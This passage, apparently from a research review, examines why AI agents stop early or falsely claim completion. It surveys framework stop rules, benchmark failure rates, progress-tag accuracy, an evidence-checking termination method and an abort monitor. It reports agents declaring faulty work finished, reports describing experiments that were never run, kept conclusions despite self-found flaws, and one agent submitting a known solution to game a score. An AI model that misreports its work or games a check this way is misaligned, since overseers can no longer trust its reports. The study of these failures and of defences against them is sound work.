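An agent framework is the software that passes a model's requests to tools, returns the results and decides whether to continue. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveys how 17 widely used frameworks make that decision. In 13 of them, the normal signal to stop comes from the model. Three others use their own state or a counter. The documentation of the last, CrewAI, did not explain how a run normally ends.

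| What ends the run | Examples |
|---|---|
| A set phrase in the model's text | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A reply that requests no tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK |
| A special "finish" tool | smolagents, AutoGPT's classic version |
| The framework's own state or a step limit | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |

The researchers chose well-known frameworks instead of sampling them, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for agents in general. Many frameworks also have a step limit as a backstop.

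Under the second rule in the table, a model that pauses to explain its plan, asks a question or reports partial progress ends the run, even if the task is unfinished. Wang and colleagues tested this rule in simulated scheduling and customer-support tasks, and 45.5% of runs stalled because the model wrote a message when it should have acted.

The rule can also mislabel the logs. Wang and colleagues read the code of OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, as it stood in August 2026. If the model replies with text and requests no tool, OpenHands records the run as "finished", which its code defines as having completed the task. It has a separate "stuck" status, but a run that stops halfway through does not automatically receive it. Anyone who selected training data by the "finished" status could therefore collect unfinished runs labelled as complete. These labels again confuse truncation with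 termination, but here the agent's own pause causes the confusion.

### Agents that finish early, late or never

Ding and colleagues counted a run as an early finish if the agent called the finish tool within 100 turns. They also counted runs in which the agent never called it, usually because the agent was waiting for a person to answer or because time had run out.

| Model | Finished within 100 turns | Never called finish | Average test score |
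|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 37.0% |

The 100-turn cutoff is a rough proxy for stopping early. A quarter of the libraries have at most 1,500 lines of code, and an agent might reasonably finish one of those in fewer turns. The more common error is probably missing agents that stop after 100 turns with work unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4 called finish in about 102 of the 104 tasks, but only five of its libraries passed all the tests. It therefore declared at least 97 incomplete or faulty libraries finished, and none of these count as early under the cutoff. The tests were hidden from the agents, so some of these failures come from misread requirements rather than skipped work.

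Ding and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Qwen3-Thinking skips testing its code because its reasoning leads it to treat the code as correct. The Instruct version of the same model averaged 213 turns, compared with 70 for the Thinking version. The two versions differ mainly in their later training, so that stage is a likely source of the difference, but it could include cut records, rewards or both.

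GPT-5's main problem, by contrast, was that it would set up part of the library and then ask whether to continue. That works when a user is there to reply, but not in a benchmark where nobody can. All of these models are at least a year old, and current ones may behave very differently.

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match to a window that ends mid-action. Eight blind people used a desktop agent based on GPT-5 for three weeks and gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications. The researchers later repeated the commands with Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, UI-TARS and Qwen3-VL. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at 52.5%.

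When a user asked the agent to save a Word document as a PDF, it opened the export options and selected PDF, but never pressed Save. A training record that ended at the same point, labelled "save this file as a PDF", would teach this behaviour. The labels in Android in the Wild carry a similar risk, because they name results that may take one more screen to reach. But the agent may just not have recognised that the dialog needed confirming, and the study was done without access to the models' training data.

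Across the five models, 2,148 attempts completed at least one required step without finishing the task. The researchers attributed 410 of these (19.1%) to termination failures, including 76 of GPT-5's 431. This category covers stopping too early, continuing without effect and repeating an action. In their main example, the agent created the new Excel sheet it was asked for, then kept adding more. Early stops within this category therefore account for at most 19.1% of these attempts, and the true share could be much lower. The researchers counted missed final actions, such as the unpressed Save button, separately.

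Unfinished subgoals were slightly more common. In 481 of the partial attempts (22.4%), the agent lost track of part of the command. For example, when asked to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, it sometimes changed only the font. Training records that were cut short could cause this, but the agent could also have forgotten the second half of the request.

### Research agents that report work they did not do

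Fei and colleagues studied 800 research runs, in which eight combinations of model and framework each attempted 100 tasks. The models included Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write a report and review its own work.

Stopping early and two other failures to change a plan together made up only about 3% of the 12,712 failures that the automated judge recorded. Unsupported reports were far more common. In 72.1% of runs, the code did not match the method described in the report. In 82.5%, the agent found a serious flaw during its own review but kept its original conclusion. The 82.5% figure is less certain because the researchers have less confidence in the group of judgements it belongs to.

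According to its log, one agent correctly identified the subproblem that was limiting its score. It tried once to fix it, failed, and used the rest of its budget to improve a subproblem on which it was already ahead. It left the most important subgoal unfinished even though it did not stop too soon.

These reports would make poor hindsight labels. If a report describes an experiment the code never ran, a label based on it pairs the agent's actions with a result they did not produce. This can happen even when the window contains the whole log.

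### Whether models know how far they have got

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models can report their own progress. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with tasks such as fixing a phone connection. The agent had to end each message to the customer with one of four progress tags: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. The researchers replayed each conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to work out the correct tag.

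| Model | Correct when partly done | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were calculated without counting some extra formatting around their tags as an error. Under the strict rules, all of GPT-6 Astra's reports counted as wrong.

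When the older models were wrong, they mostly underestimated progress rather than claiming success too early. Among the five models that did worst when a task was partly done, 82% to 90% of the wrong tags named an earlier stage, and the rest claimed completion. The last three models in the table did worst after completion, where all their wrong tags named an earlier stage.

Some of this caution is reasonable, because in 20 of the 114 tasks the right outcome is to transfer the customer to a human, which a model may not regard as resolving the problem. In the other tasks, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion before the customer indicated that the problem was solved. An agent trained on many false endings would probably tend to report completion too early, although these tags are not the signal that normally ends a run.

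Models still stop early in this benchmark. In one run without a simulated customer, a GPT model measured a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, far below the required 200, and declared the task done. In this mode, GPT-5.5 scored zero on 30 of the 114 tasks, and GPT-4.1 scored zero on 63. Wang and colleagues point out that a zero does not prove that the agent stopped too soon, since it may instead have done the wrong thing.

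The most useful evidence about causes comes from a controlled test with scripted tasks. The researchers removed a tool the model needed and assigned the remaining step to another system. The task was no closer to completion, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. A change in the immediate situation can therefore greatly increase false reports without any change in training.

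### Requiring evidence before an agent may stop

Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, tested evidence-carrying termination. Under this method, the agent can propose to stop, but an ordinary program makes the final decision by checking the proposal against a record of what happened.

The check uses three documents. A contract, written before the run, lists every answer the task requires and what counts as evidence for it. A ledger records each tool call, including whether it succeeded and which items and dates its result covers. When the agent wants to stop, it submits a certificate that gives each answer, the ledger entries that support it, and the calculation that derives the answer from those entries.

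The program first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, and that no required answer is missing. For each answer, it then checks that the cited entries exist, succeeded and cover the right items and dates. Finally, it repeats the calculation. For a numerical answer $v_j$ based on ledger entries $E_j$ and an allowed calculation $f_j$, it requires

$$\lvert f_j(E_j) - v_j \rvert \le \epsilon_j,$$

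where $\epsilon_j$ is the tolerance set by the contract. If any check fails, the agent has to continue and receives the reason.

For the renamed function, a contract could require a passing test run and a search that finds no use of the old name, both performed after the last edit. A message that the function "has been renamed" would not satisfy the contract. An agent that had changed only the definition could not meet the search requirement.

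Liu compared this method with a controller modelled on an existing agent system, which uses simple rules to accept many proposals to stop. The test used 22 tasks, such as looking up a value or comparing two periods, with invented data. Each run started either with enough evidence to answer or with a fault, such as a missing answer or a result for the wrong date. With three repetitions, each method had 66 runs of each kind.

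| Method | Unsupported stops (of 66) | Finished runs not allowed to stop (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison controller | 40 | 0 | 92 |
| Language model that reads the whole log | 18 | 21 | 64 |
| Evidence-carrying termination | 0 | 0 | 97 |

The language model also reduced unsupported stops, but it prevented a third of the finished runs from ending. The program allowed no unsupported stops and let every finished run end.

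Preventing an early stop was usually not enough to complete the task. All 66 runs that started with enough evidence finished, so only 31 of the 66 faulty runs can have reached a supported answer. The rest did not reach one within their limit of four decisions and three extra tool calls. The oracle tests on robots showed the same pattern.

Compared with the controller, the method used 0.9 more turns, 4,653 more tokens and 2.3 more seconds per run, which cost about a quarter of a cent. These figures exclude the work of writing contracts, which is probably the larger burden for real software. A contract for "rename the function" is short, but one for "make the login page more reliable" would be hard to write in advance.

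The result of zero is also less surprising than it looks, because Liu designed most of the faults around conditions that the program checks. In a separate test on fixed logs, removing the check for missing answers let through all 36 cases where the agent had omitted one. A contract that omitted the callers would have the same gap. The program also can't detect false entries in the ledger, and Liu has not tested the method on code edits.

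### Labels that come from the outcome of the whole run

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses short windows to teach the opposite kind of stop, in which a monitor ends a coding agent's run because the run will probably fail. Each window contains the agent's three most recent actions and their results. Its label depends on whether the whole run passed the tests, not on what happens in the window. Every window from a failed run is labelled "abort". In a successful run, the windows at the last two steps are labelled "deliver" and all earlier ones "continue".

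A window here can end halfway through a rename without making its label false, because the label doesn't indicate whether the rename is complete. The "deliver" label does depend on where a run ends, but only for runs that passed the tests, and the monitor never uses that label to stop an agent.

If an agent works well for 30 steps and then makes a fatal mistake, its first 30 windows are also labelled "abort". Many of them look just like windows from successful runs, which limits how well any monitor can do. At the fifth step of runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor gave a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

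The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly stop about 5% of successful runs. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it stopped just 1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs, but it caught only 5% of the failures. The cost per solved task fell by 4.5%. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, the cost fell by 24.2%, but the monitor stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same benchmark, it stopped 8.4% of such runs.

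A stopping threshold that works on one set of tasks can therefore cause many early stops on another. These early stops may be acceptable to someone paying for thousands of attempts, but not to a person who needs one particular bug fixed.

### Separating the possible causes

At least four things could make a software agent stop early, and each would leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for | Records needed |
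|---|---|---|
| Cut training data | Stops at the same kinds of step where training records end | Full logs, the position of each cut and the reason for it |
| Rewards for finishing | Early stops that appear or increase during reinforcement learning | Reward rules, tests and saved versions of the model |
| Weak checking | Fewer early stops when something forces a check | None, if the agent can be run again |
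| Context limits | Stops that move when the limit changes | None, if the limit can be changed |

Weak checking has the best support. Liu's program eliminated unsupported stops without retraining the model. Yang and colleagues found that telling Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the relevant files before changing anything raised its success rate on about 15,000 tasks from 88.7% to 95.4%, though this doesn't show how many of the failures were early stops.

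The evidence on context limits is weaker. Models with very long limits did best on NL2Repo-Bench, but they also differ from the others in many ways. Qwen3-Thinking finished early after relatively few turns, which makes a full context a less likely explanation, although its reasoning may fill the context quickly.

Rewards could teach early stopping if the tests used in training cover only part of the task. If the tests never call the renamed function from another file, an agent can leave the callers unchanged and still receive full reward, and any penalty for long runs then favours stopping before updating them. Fei and colleagues describe agents that satisfied a scoring rule without doing the work, including one that submitted a known solution instead of training a model. This shows that agents sometimes do this, but not that rewards during training taught them to.

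The evidence that cut training data makes software agents stop early is only circumstantial. Cut data could explain the unpressed Save button, but weak checking would explain it equally well. The two causes can also work together, because a record that ends before the tests run leaves out an example of checking.

To tell the possible causes apart, researchers would need the training records, including any end markers or summaries that developers added, and a record of which parts they masked. They could then compare where the agent stops with where the records end, as suggested for robots. Saved versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning would show when the early stops first appeared. Settling the cause would still require retraining the model with the false endings masked and everything else unchanged.

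Small open models make that affordable. Cheng and colleagues produced all 5,723 of their tasks and runs for about $1,000. With a dataset of that size, researchers could adapt the controlled experiment proposed earlier by adding a false summary to half of the runs they cut mid-edit.
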